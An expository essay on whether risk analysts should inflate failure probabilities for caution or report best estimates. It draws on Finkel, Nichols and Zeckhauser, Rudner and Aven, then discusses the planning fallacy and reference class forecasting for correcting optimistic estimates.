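Finkel objects to the alternative of averaging the theories, weighted by their probabilities, because the result would depend on the assessors' personal opinions about each theory. The National Research Council committee was also wary of averaging. If one theory predicts 2,000 deaths and another predicts none, weighting them equally gives 1,000, which neither theory supports. The committee compares this to foolishly sending relief workers to Alabama because it is halfway between New Orleans and Tampa, when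 a hurricane could hit either city.

But always using the most cautious plausible theory can conflict with the cost rule. Finkel imagines that the traveller doesn't know whether her airline has one ticket agent and a 20-minute queue, or a dozen agents and no queue. He thinks she would plan for the queue as long as it was plausible. But with a cost ratio of nine to one, she should allow the full 20 minutes only if the chance of a queue is above 1 in 10. At 1 in 20, the queue is still plausible but the extra wait isn't worth it. Finkel doesn't say how probable a theory has to be to count as plausible, so the amount of caution still depends on the opinions of the scientists who decide which theories qualify.

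For a regulator, starting with a high estimate has the practical advantage of giving companies a reason to pay for research that might lower it. Finkel believes that researchers put much more money and attention into theories that would lower risk estimates than into those that would raise them. A plant operator, who holds the test records and wants the plant to run, has a similar incentive. But Finkel concedes that this incentive can disappear. If the EPA always uses the animal test with the worst result, a company that already has one bad result gains nothing by running more tests.

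### When the evidence is strong enough

The argument from inductive risk, from the philosophy of science, is a more general argument that analysts can't ignore the consequences of being wrong. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

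Rudner anticipates the objection that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide what to accept. He answers that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, and so must still make the same judgment about that hypothesis.

This answer gives little support to overestimation. Worrying about the consequences of getting the pump's failure probability wrong gives an analyst a reason to collect more test data or report a wider range, but not to report 1 in 100 when the evidence points to 1 in 1,000. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is faulty, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy-makers, arguing that in practice they can't avoid value judgments.

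Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, uses studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that the consequences of error also matter earlier, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Suppose, similarly, that a pump once took 40 seconds to reach full speed instead of the usual 10. Counting that start as a failure rather than a success would raise the analyst's estimate from 2 failures in 2,000 starts to 3 in 2,000. If the records don't show whether 40 seconds would have been too slow, she still has to classify the start, and she can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse.

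An analyst can also record the choice and give both results. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgments, and an analyst who raises a failure probability without saying so is hiding a value judgment.

### What the calculation leaves out

Cautious assumptions can also compensate for hazards missing from the calculation. Finkel lists several omissions common in risk assessments at the time. Analysts counted the contaminated water people drank but often left out the vapour they breathed in the shower, which could be the larger dose. They also assumed that everyone was equally susceptible to cancer. Finkel tentatively suggests that 5% of people are at least 25 times as susceptible as the typical person. If so, an estimate that is right for the typical person is too low for the population as a whole by a factor of more than seven.

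Correcting only the errors that overstate a risk can therefore make an estimate worse. At a smelter in Tacoma, the EPA cut its estimate of arsenic emissions from the main stacks about fourfold. It also found that leaks from valves and other equipment released about twice as much arsenic as it had assumed. The leaks were closer to the ground, where people would breathe them in, so the two corrections roughly balanced. If the EPA had corrected only the figure for the stacks, its estimate of the risk would have fallen too far.

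Nobody can know whether the errors balance without a check. Finkel cites a comparison by Allen, Crump and Shipp of about 23 substances with both animal and human data. On average, the standard animal-based estimates were close to the cancer rates in people, though some were far too high and others far too low. As Finkel acknowledges, critics could object that the comparison leaves out chemicals that cause cancer in rodents but have no known effect on people. Even taken at face value, the result is evidence that the EPA's procedures were roughly calibrated on average, not that estimates should be too high.

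Finkel concludes that anyone who wants to replace a cautious assumption should show that the change doesn't make the overall estimate less accurate. That is a sensible condition for revising an estimate that already contains cautious steps and known gaps. But it is a poor reason to add more caution, because an analyst who knows about the dose from vapour in the shower can estimate it and include it.

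## The case for best estimates and cautious decisions

Three years before Finkel's article, the Harvard economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that caution belongs in the decision rather than the estimate. They accepted that society might want to spend heavily on preventing cancer, but objected to the EPA overstating the risk to bring this about. They compared the problem to choosing between two reading programmes, one of which works better for poor students. Someone who cares most about those students should give their progress more weight when choosing, rather than exaggerate how well the programme works.

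### Assessors estimate, policy makers decide

Nichols and Zeckhauser want risk assessors to estimate risks and policy makers to decide what to do about them. This keeps policy makers from adjusting an estimate to suit a policy they already prefer, and from having to accept a policy choice that the assessors built into the estimate. At the EPA, the administrator and political deputies usually saw only a "plausible upper bound" for a cancer risk, and rarely the range or the most likely value. The assessors had therefore already decided how cautious to be, although the officials were accountable for the decision.

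In one of the article's examples, the risk from a chemical is 1 in 100,000 under one set of assumptions and 1 in 10,000 under another. The assessors think the lower figure has a 90% chance of being right. The mean is 0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000, or about 2 in 100,000. This is a fifth of the cautious figure but nearly twice the most likely one.

Nichols and Zeckhauser would base most decisions on the mean, but they also want assessors to report the range and the probability of each value in it. Policy makers who receive only a wide range have to make the scientific judgment themselves. Finkel also wants managers to see the whole distribution, so the two sides disagree mainly about which single figure to act on.

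The probabilities are the weak point of this proposal. Nobody can calculate that one theory of cancer has a 90% chance of being right, and Nichols and Zeckhauser admit that at several steps the only option is to ask several experts for their opinions. They call the full approach a long-range goal. In the meantime, they suggest more realistic assumptions about how pollution spreads and how people behave, and a change in statistical method that could halve the overestimation.

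### The two chemicals

Suppose someone has to choose which of two chemicals to be exposed to. Chemical A gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Her chance of getting cancer from a year of B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Choosing A would therefore double her risk, even though A may seem the cautious choice because B could be ten times worse.

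Some people defend upper bounds on the grounds that most of us are risk-averse. Nichols and Zeckhauser reply with the example of fire insurance. Many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, although the expected loss is only $100. They pay the extra because losing a house would be so bad, even if they think a fire is unlikely. With the chemicals, there are only two outcomes, cancer or no cancer, so someone who wants to avoid cancer should choose the chemical less likely to cause it, however risk-averse she is.

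The choice is less clear for a whole population. If 100,000 people are exposed, A causes about 10 cancers a year. B has a 5% chance of causing 100 a year and a 95% chance of causing none, for an average of 5. A regulator might still choose A to rule out 100 cancers a year. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that deaths are worse when they happen together. They point out that if the harm from an accident rose with the square of the number killed, one accident that killed 1,000 people would be as bad as a million separate deaths. A regulator who disagrees can give large accidents extra weight when comparing outcomes, but to do that properly she needs to know that B has a 5% chance of causing 100 cancers a year.

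Finkel objects to averaging for a different reason. He argues that most people can tell half a loaf of bread from a coin flip for a whole one, and that the public may want to know whether it faces "half a risk" or "half a chance at double the risk". This is a good reason to report the two possibilities for B alongside the mean. The regulator can also see from them that further research on B could be valuable, which it couldn't see from the mean alone. But neither point justifies reporting only the 1 in 1,000.

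### When the dispute makes no difference

For a single yes-or-no decision, a cautious estimate and a cautious threshold can have the same effect. Suppose a plant manager will buy a second pump if the first one's failure probability is above 1 in 500. The evidence supports 1 in 1,000, so she doesn't buy it. If the analyst multiplies the estimate by ten and reports 1 in 100, the manager buys the pump. She would also buy it if the analyst reported 1 in 1,000 and she lowered her threshold to 1 in 5,000.

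If p is the estimated probability, t is the threshold and k is the safety factor, then k × p is greater than t exactly when p is greater than t/k. If k is always the same and the manager knows it, this decision comes out the same whether the analyst multiplies the estimate by k or the manager divides the threshold by k.

Thresholds can be very cautious. The National Academies chapter on uncertainty describes a 1978 analysis by Talbot Page, who compared the cost of regulating a harmless substance with the cost of failing to regulate a harmful one. If these costs are c and m, and p is the probability that the substance is harmful, regulation has the lower expected cost when

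p × m > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c/(c + m)

If missing a harmful substance is 19 times as bad as regulating a harmless one, the regulator should act whenever the probability that a substance is harmful is above 5%. Page thought that for many environmental risks "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety was enough to justify regulation. People would lose little by giving up a food colouring, for example. But Page's rule only works as intended if the probability isn't inflated. If an assessor has multiplied it by four, the regulator will act on any substance with more than a 1.25% chance of being harmful, although the 19-to-1 ratio that justified the 5% threshold hasn't changed.

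Sometimes the person who wants more caution can't change the threshold. If a law sets the acceptable risk at 1 in a million and an analyst thinks that is too lax, she may feel that raising her estimate is the only way to protect people. She might be right that the law is too lax. But raising the estimate changes the standard without telling the legislators who set it, and they might have had reasons for choosing 1 in a million.

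### Ranking and comparing risks

The equivalence no longer holds when people use the estimates to compare risks with different safety factors. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but the assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. If the true risks are 2 and 1 in 100,000, the reported risks are 4 and 10 in 100,000. A policy maker would conclude that B is more dangerous. If the substances were competing pesticides and she banned B, farmers would use more A, and each farmer who switched would double the risk.

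Assessors are likely to exaggerate some risks more than others because they have more room to exaggerate when they know less. Nichols and Zeckhauser observe that estimates of the lives that air bags would save seemed far apart if they differed by a factor of two, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. Choosing the highest plausible figure therefore raises estimates of cancer risks much more than estimates of traffic risks.

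They also describe the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol, which critics feared would increase the amount of benzene, a carcinogen. Assessors based the benzene estimate on workers who breathed very high concentrations, and extrapolated to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. The lead estimate included only effects documented near the levels people experienced, and its heart disease figure covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. The estimated harm from lead was still far greater, with possibly 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease against fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at service stations. So exaggerating one risk more than the other did not reverse this decision, though it might have reversed one where the true risks were closer.

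Even applying the same safety factor to every component can distort a comparison. In *Understanding Relative Risk*, El-Shanawany (2014) considers a plant with two independent lines of protection, each with a best-estimate failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and a conservative estimate of 1 in 100. An accident happens only if both lines fail. For 12 hours a year, one line is out of service for maintenance and the plant depends on the other.

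| Estimates used | Both lines in service | One line out for maintenance | Increase in risk | Share of annual risk from the 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 times | 12% |
| Best estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 58% |

The safety factor of ten applies twice when both lines are in service, but only once during maintenance. The conservative figures therefore overstate the risk all year but understate the share that comes from maintenance. A manager using them would expect halving the maintenance time to remove about 6% of the annual risk, whereas the reduction based on the best estimates is about 29%.

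The effect is this large only if the two lines fail independently. If one failure in twenty had a cause that disabled both lines, as with the pair of pumps described earlier, maintenance would raise the risk about 20-fold on the best estimates and 17-fold on the conservative ones, so the distortion would nearly disappear. El-Shanawany's result is therefore most relevant to plants that use different kinds of equipment to avoid common-cause failures.

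### Learning from failures, and adding caution twice

A best estimate also helps people notice when something has changed. Suppose a pump wears out until it fails once in every 200 starts, and the plant records five failures in the next 1,000. An analyst who had estimated 1 in 1,000 would have expected one failure. The chance of five or more from a pump in good condition would be less than 1%, so she would investigate. A colleague who had inflated the estimate to 1 in 100 to be cautious would have expected ten, and might treat five as good news and delay the repair.

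The analyst and the manager may also both add caution without realising that the other has done so. Suppose the analyst multiplies the pump's failure probability by ten, and the manager, who thinks she is reading a best estimate, lowers her threshold from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. She will now buy a second pump whenever the best estimate of the first one's failure probability is above 1 in 50,000, which is a safety factor of a hundred when each of them wanted ten.

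Finkel has no doubt that analysts or regulators sometimes take a figure meant as an upper confidence limit, treat it as a central estimate, and then raise it further. He calls this a problem of education and does not think it counts against upper limits themselves. Clear labels would help, but a label can get lost when someone copies a number into another document. A best estimate copied without its label at least doesn't contain a hidden safety factor. Managers who suspect exaggeration may instead discount the figures they receive.

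### Two objections that Finkel accepts

Finkel calls two arguments against conservatism "very potent". One is that some estimates are more cautious than others, as in his example of the two waste sites. One estimate might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and the other a 1 in 10 chance, and the regulator wouldn't know which was which. Suppose an agency reports both risks as 1 in 10,000, and each has a lognormal distribution with a standard error of a factor of 5. The best estimate of the second risk would be about 18 times that of the first.

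Finkel points out that regulators would still rank some risks wrongly if they used central estimates. He suggests that analysts report the uncertainty in the ratio between two risks, so that a regulator can see how confident to be about their order. This would help whichever estimates she uses. But random errors in the best estimates would not consistently favour one kind of risk, whereas uneven conservatism tends to raise the ranking of the least understood risks. A mean estimate also rises with uncertainty, but only by as much as the possible extra harm justifies.

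The other is that companies have no reason to run more animal tests if the EPA always uses the highest result. That rule also biases the estimates. Suppose each test is equally likely to come out above or below the true value. The chance that the highest result is too high is 50% with one test, 75% with two and 94% with four, so a substance tends to look more dangerous the more often it is tested.

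Finkel gives the example of a protein that is essential to certain kidney cancers in male rats and seems to be unique to those animals. The true risk to humans from some substances, perhaps including unleaded petrol, may therefore be zero. Agencies that relied on the male rats and discarded every other test result could have been badly wrong. Finkel supports combining the results of comparable animal tests, partly because this would give companies a reason to run more of them.

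As Finkel argues, a high initial estimate can still encourage research if new results can bring it down. But the estimate doesn't have to be inflated, because an operator who starts from a best estimate also has a reason to test the pump if a thousand clean starts would lower the figure. Finkel still thinks both objections matter less than the weaknesses in his critics' alternatives.

### Can an estimate be free of value judgments?

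Nichols and Zeckhauser's division of labour assumes that assessors can produce an estimate without deciding how bad each kind of error would be. Rudner denied this in 1953, arguing that a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and should leave the choice of action to whoever has to act.

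Jeffrey discusses the decision to vaccinate a child against polio. A parent can go ahead without accepting as certain that the vaccine contains no live virus, though people commonly describe the decision that way. If she puts the chance of live virus at 1 in a million, she can compare that with the chance that her child will catch polio without the vaccine.

His reply applies well to the pump. One manager might use its failure probability to decide whether to buy a second pump, another to plan maintenance, and a third to prioritize repairs. A mistake would do a different amount of harm in each case, so no single safety factor would suit all three managers, but each can apply their own to a best estimate.

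In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) extends this point to public policy. A town worried about floods could build levees, move residents or improve its evacuation plans, and overestimating the flood risk would have different consequences in each case. An analyst who took those consequences into account would have to produce a separate estimate for every option, which MacGillivray considers impossible in practice. He also asks why scientists should decide which errors are worse, since they are unelected and have no special expertise in ethics.

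MacGillivray recognizes that people have to use their values to decide which risks to study, which options to consider and what counts as harm. He wants neutrality only in the core scientific work of weighing evidence, choosing models and estimating quantities, where the analyst should try to match reality. He also accepts that cautious rules based on worst cases may be useful when uncertainty is very deep, for example in tsunami warning systems, where too little protection would probably do far more harm than too much. These rules make the decision cautious, but the analyst still reports the uncertainty as it is.

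Some of Rudner's defenders repeat his point that scientists must still accept their probabilities, which are uncertain too. MacGillivray answers that the probability can include this uncertainty. For example, an analyst can report the mean of the pump's distribution without accepting any single value in it.

Douglas's objection about the choice of methods and data is harder to answer, because analysts can't calculate any probability until they have made those choices. MacGillivray responds that analysts should use several models, vary the assumptions, and report the results for every reasonable version of the data.

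This works for a few choices, but not all of them. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 combinations, and someone has to decide which are reasonable enough to run and which to put in the summary. MacGillivray accepts that a full analysis of uncertainty is expensive and that analysts can rarely cover every source of it. So the objection shows that values can influence an estimate, but not that analysts should use them to push it upwards. When a pump starts slowly, for example, the analyst can often decide whether to count that as a failure by asking how quickly the reactor needs cooling water, without considering which error would be worse.

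When the evidence can't settle a choice, a shared convention is usually better than a personal judgment. MacGillivray notes that many regulators have rules about which models to use and how to weigh different kinds of evidence, and that an institution has more time and authority than a single analyst to consider the consequences of error. If such a rule is deliberately cautious, the institution can say so, and readers can find out how the rule affected an estimate.

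### Reporting how much the analyst knows

In *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments*, Terje Aven (2016), a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, concludes that analysts should avoid conservatism and use their best judgments, so that managers can compare options meaningfully. He also describes the usual defence of pessimistic inputs, which is that if a system meets the criteria even with those inputs, there is strong support for thinking that the real risk meets them too. Because a best estimate can look more solid than it is, Aven would have analysts add a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when the assumptions do, and a judgment of how strong the knowledge behind the probabilities is.

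The usual defence of pessimistic inputs is sound when a system passes easily, and using them can then save a lot of work. But if the system fails, nobody knows whether the problem is the system or the inputs. A sensitivity analysis lets the manager see which it is. For the pump whose water might be dirty, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, and using the valve figure from the plant with the silted intake raises it to 1 in 500. That is the manager's threshold for buying a second pump, so it would be worth testing the water before deciding.

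Strength of knowledge is harder to express, because a word like "weak" can mean different things to different readers. MacGillivray mentions that analysts can be more precise by saying how much they would expect new data to change their estimate. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of failing on any given start is 1 in 1,000 for each of two pumps. The first estimate is based on 2 failures in 2,000 starts. The second is an engineer's judgment that deserves only as much weight as 0.1 failures in 100 starts. If each pump failed on its next start, the first estimate would rise to about 1 in 670 and the second to about 1 in 90.

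Aven (2019), in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, asks that the judged probabilities of undesirable events be small enough and that the knowledge supporting them be strong enough. He doesn't specify how strong the knowledge must be, so managers would have to set that standard. A manager could decide, for example, to do without a backup pump only if the estimate would stay below 1 in 500 after one more failure. The first pump passes this test and the second doesn't, although the best estimate for both is 1 in 1,000.

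## The case for correcting optimism from past errors

Aven asks analysts to use their best judgments, but people's best judgments about their own work can be consistently optimistic. An analyst who follows his advice may underestimate the risk without meaning to. One response is to compare past estimates with what happened, measure the usual error, and adjust the new estimate by that amount. Psychologists and planners developed this method to predict how long projects take and how much they cost. It is less clear whether the method works for failure probabilities.

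### The planning fallacy

Scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long their projects will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977; published as an article in 1979). They cited a 1970 study that found the same bias in engineers' estimates of repair times for power stations. Wishful thinking explains some of this bias, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for doing so.

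Kahneman and Tversky attribute this optimism to what is now called the inside view, in which planners think through the steps of their own project and the difficulties it might meet. Someone who takes the outside view asks how long similar projects took. The inside view tends to give low estimates because many small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, unusual weather or other disruptions. If there are ten possible disruptions, each independent and with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers them one at a time and judges each unlikely may still expect a smooth project.

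In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) retells a story of Kahneman's. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought that his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his first estimate, but hadn't used that knowledge.

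### Students and their deadlines

In the first of five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis to predict when they would submit it. Each student gave a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as poorly as possible.

| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
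|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, not counting four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. The difference between this and their average worst-case forecast of 48.6 days is small enough to be due to chance. But almost everyone should meet a true worst-case date, and fewer than half of the students met theirs. Their worst-case forecasts were closer to medians than to upper bounds, so an analyst who asks a system's builders for a pessimistic figure may not get a conservative one.

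The students' worst-case forecasts were less biased than their best estimates, but no more accurate. They missed by an average of 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates, because some students were far too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic.

The best estimates still contained useful information, since students who predicted a later date tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). Multiplying every best estimate by 55.5/33.9, or about 1.64, would have removed the average bias and kept the students in the same order. That factor is calculated from the same students' outcomes, so a fair test would apply it to the next year's students.

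In the second and third studies, the students also said how certain they were of finishing school projects on time. They were 74% certain on average in one study and 84% in the other, but only 37% and 44% finished by the predicted date. In the third study they thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about problems that might come up, and 1% about problems they had had before. They explained their own past lateness with more temporary and specific causes than they gave for their friends' lateness. The author in the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's example reasoned in a similar way, dismissing two recent fires on the grounds that new precautions would prevent any more.

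Reminding people of the past isn't enough to correct this. In the fourth study, students who had just recalled their earlier assignments still underestimated their completion time by a day, about as much as students who hadn't. The bias disappeared only when students also had to work out when they would finish if this assignment went like earlier ones, and describe how that could happen. Their predictions still missed by about two days on average, in one direction or the other, the same as before. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) retested another proposed cure, listing reasons why an exam might go badly, and found no effect.

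Relying on the past can also lead people to overcorrect. Students in the fourth study remembered finishing most assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished the one in the study roughly three to five days before. They would have been too pessimistic if they had relied on their memories. In the fifth study, other students predicted when those students would finish and overestimated the time by 1.7 days, whereas the students doing the work had underestimated it by 1.3.

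Later researchers have found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*. Working in a group seems to make it worse, based on two studies of business students reported by Jarrett (2005) in *Is your time always running out?*. But *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers disagree about whether people usually underestimate or overestimate. Familiarity with the task may partly explain the disagreement. In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) compared nine surgeons' estimates with the actual times in 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3%, but not the time they spent operating.

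### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a systematic way of taking the outside view. As Flyvbjerg describes it, the forecaster goes through three steps:

1. Choose a group of similar past projects, large enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find out how far each project's outcome differed from its forecast, and arrange the results as a distribution.
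3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing percentage overruns instead of total costs. A forecaster may find few projects with costs comparable to those of a new kind of product, but many projects share the problem of realistic planning.

They also give a formula for combining the inside and outside views:

estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

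Here r is the correlation between the expert's past predictions and the outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but similar books sell 4,000 on average. If he correctly picks the better seller of two books 80% of the time, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. If his impressions had no predictive value, r would be zero and the best estimate would be 4,000.

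Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects suggest how large the corrections might need to be. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast after inflation, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate over 70 years. Rail projects also attracted 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Road traffic forecasts had a much smaller average error of 9.5%, though half were wrong by more than 20% in either direction. A single correction factor would improve road traffic forecasts little, because most of their error is scatter rather than bias.

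In 2003, the UK Treasury told officials to use data from past projects to correct for optimism in their estimates. The Department for Transport adopted reference class forecasting for large projects the next year. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016), planners have also used the method in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which replaced earlier editions in February, contains the current rules for appraising public spending. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* sets out how to correct for optimism. Officials should explicitly adjust a project's estimated costs, benefits and duration using data from similar projects, then allow for what is unusual about their own. Those without better data can use standard percentages for broad types of project. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* takes these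 from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald of the size and causes of past overruns.

### Correcting a bias and buying a reserve

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations*, published for officials in June 2026, includes several worked examples about an invented project called Willow. Willow costs £2 million to set up, and its benefits exceed its costs by about £582,000. The set-up cost could therefore rise by 29%, to about £2.582 million, before Willow stopped being worth the money.

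Suppose that the £2 million has not yet been adjusted for optimism, and that ten similar projects overran by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 80 and 150%. The median overrun is 25% and the mean is 40%.

| Allowance | Set-up budget | Past projects it would have covered | Willow's net benefit at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £2.0 million | 1 of 10 | £582,000 |
| Median, 25% | £2.5 million | 5 of 10 | £82,000 |
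| Mean, 40% | £2.8 million | 7 of 10 | −£218,000 |
| 50% | £3.0 million | 8 of 10 | −£418,000 |

Adding the mean overrun corrects the bias. If a government built ten projects like Willow and they overran as the past ten did, they would cost £28 million in total, which a 40% allowance on each would exactly cover. Using the median instead would leave the government £3 million short.

Adding 50% provides a reserve. A department that wants to avoid asking the Treasury for more money may reasonably set aside £3 million and return what it doesn't spend. But it shouldn't use that figure to decide whether a project is worth building. If the benefits would justify a set-up cost of up to £2.9 million, the project is worth building on average, but an official who counted the full £3 million as a cost would reject it.

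Even the reserve is less likely to be enough than the record implies. If the new project is equally likely to take any place when all eleven are ranked by overrun, its chance of overrunning by more than 50% is 3 in 11, or 27%, not 20%.

The mean also depends heavily on the project that overran by 150%. Without it, the mean falls to 28% and Willow passes by about £26,000. Someone who wants Willow to go ahead has a motive to argue that this project wasn't comparable. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that optimism can re-enter in this way, and asks for objective evidence before anyone reduces a correction.

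### Measured corrections and guesses

Analysts could apply the same method to failure probabilities if the records were good enough. Suppose a company's past estimates implied that its pumps would fail 10 times in a certain number of starts, but they failed 30 times. Its analyst would then triple her next estimate, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. As with the Forum's two fires, this is calibration rather than conservatism. If the pumps had failed only four times, she would have used the same method to lower the estimate.

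An analyst who triples a risk estimate because builders are usually optimistic might be right, but might also make the estimate worse. Kahneman and Tversky say that planners who allow for delays usually allow too little, because they stay too close to their first estimate. The observers in Buehler's fifth study made the opposite mistake. If the company's estimates were already three times too high, tripling them would make them nine times too high.

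A correction also needs enough data. If 30 failures occurred where 10 were expected, the 95% confidence interval for the correction factor runs from about 2 to 4. If three occurred where one was expected, it runs from about 0.6 to 9, so the estimates might actually have been too high.

The correction also applies only to estimates made the same way as the old ones. If analysts learn about the factor of three and start adding their own allowance, the company will correct for the same optimism twice.

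### What causes overruns

Flyvbjerg blames the overruns on a mixture of honest optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which a project's promoters deliberately understate its cost to get it approved. He expects misrepresentation to matter more, relative to optimism, as political pressure increases. He argues that poor data and models can't explain the overruns, because errors would then average out near zero and forecasts would improve over time, and neither has happened.

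Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, dispute this account and put more weight on changes in a project's scope after the first estimate. If Willow's promoters add a second building halfway through, the extra cost will appear as an overrun even if the estimate was accurate for the original plan.

Choosing projects by their estimated cost could also produce overruns, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose two projects would each cost £10 million, and honest estimators put one at £8 million and the other at £12 million. The estimates are right on average, but a government that picks the project with the lower estimate will see a 25% overrun. So an average overrun above zero doesn't by itself show that the estimators were optimistic or dishonest. A company that picks the design with the lowest estimated failure probability can underestimate its risk in the same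 way.

For a budget, the cause of past overruns may not matter much, as long as future projects go wrong in the same ways. The department has to pay for the second building whether or not anyone was optimistic. But if the promoters are lying, they can respond to a 40% correction by lowering their estimates further. And if changes of scope caused the overruns, a project with a fixed design needs a smaller correction. A safety analyst would also need to know whether past pumps failed more often than predicted because the estimates were optimistic, or because operators later used the pumps for something else.

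Flyvbjerg says his method avoids both optimism and deception because the forecaster relies on past outcomes and doesn't have to judge anyone's ability. But someone still has to choose the reference class, which takes "both art and science" according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The paper describes finding past projects with valid data as the hardest and slowest part.

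### Whether corrected forecasts are more accurate

Flyvbjerg's overrun figures show why forecasts might need correcting, but they can't show that corrected forecasts are more accurate, because none of the several hundred forecasts he reviewed had used the method. In one experiment he cites, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Other students, who had first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave average ratings 20% lower. This is evidence that the outside view reduces overconfidence, but the experiment did not test budget forecasts.

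Kahneman and Tversky presented their own procedure more cautiously, as a set of suggestions that had not yet been systematically evaluated. *The Oxford Olympics Study* quotes a much stronger endorsement from 2011, when Kahneman called the method the "single most important piece of advice" for making forecasts more accurate. Flyvbjerg had used the same phrase about Kahneman and Tversky's advice five years earlier, so the endorsement adds little independent evidence.

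A proper test would compare corrected and uncorrected forecasts for projects that weren't in the reference class. It would report the average bias separately from the typical size of the errors, because Buehler's results suggest that a correction can make forecasts right on average without making any single forecast much more reliable. Such a correction is enough for setting the total budget of a large programme, but it won't help a manager decide which of two pumps to repair first.

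### From budgets to failure probabilities

Safety analysts already take the outside view for many components. Idaho National Laboratory's industry averages are a reference class, and an analyst who updates them with a plant's own history combines the inside and outside views, much as the publisher does. Optimism can more easily affect judgments where there is no such record, such as a claim that new precautions will prevent fires or the choice of which failures to include in a fault tree.

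Safety analysts may not share the planners' bias, because they are supposed to think about what could go wrong rather than how to finish the job. The observers in Buehler's fifth study were about four times as likely as the people doing the work to mention possible problems, and their predictions were too pessimistic. An independent analyst may resemble those observers, but an author who sets out to argue that an aircraft is safe, as Haddon-Cave described, is more like the students predicting when they would finish their own work.

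An analyst also cannot take the size of the correction from building projects. Raising a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 by 44.7%, the figure for rail cost overruns, gives about 1.4 in 1,000, but rail overruns are not evidence that this is the right amount, or even that the estimate should go up. The optimism that makes projects late could also make failure estimates too low in at least three ways, and each would need its own evidence.

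Shortened testing is one way an estimate could become too optimistic. Suppose a company planned 3,000 test starts for the invented pump but ran late and had time for only the 1,000 clean starts behind the estimate of 1 in 1,000. If the analyst wrote the safety case in advance, counting all 3,000 starts as successes, and never updated it, she would report 1 in 2,000, half the estimate the evidence supports. Showing that this happens in practice would require evidence that late projects cut safety tests and that analysts still count the missing tests as successes. Those tests might also have found faults for the engineers to fix, but showing that would require separate evidence.

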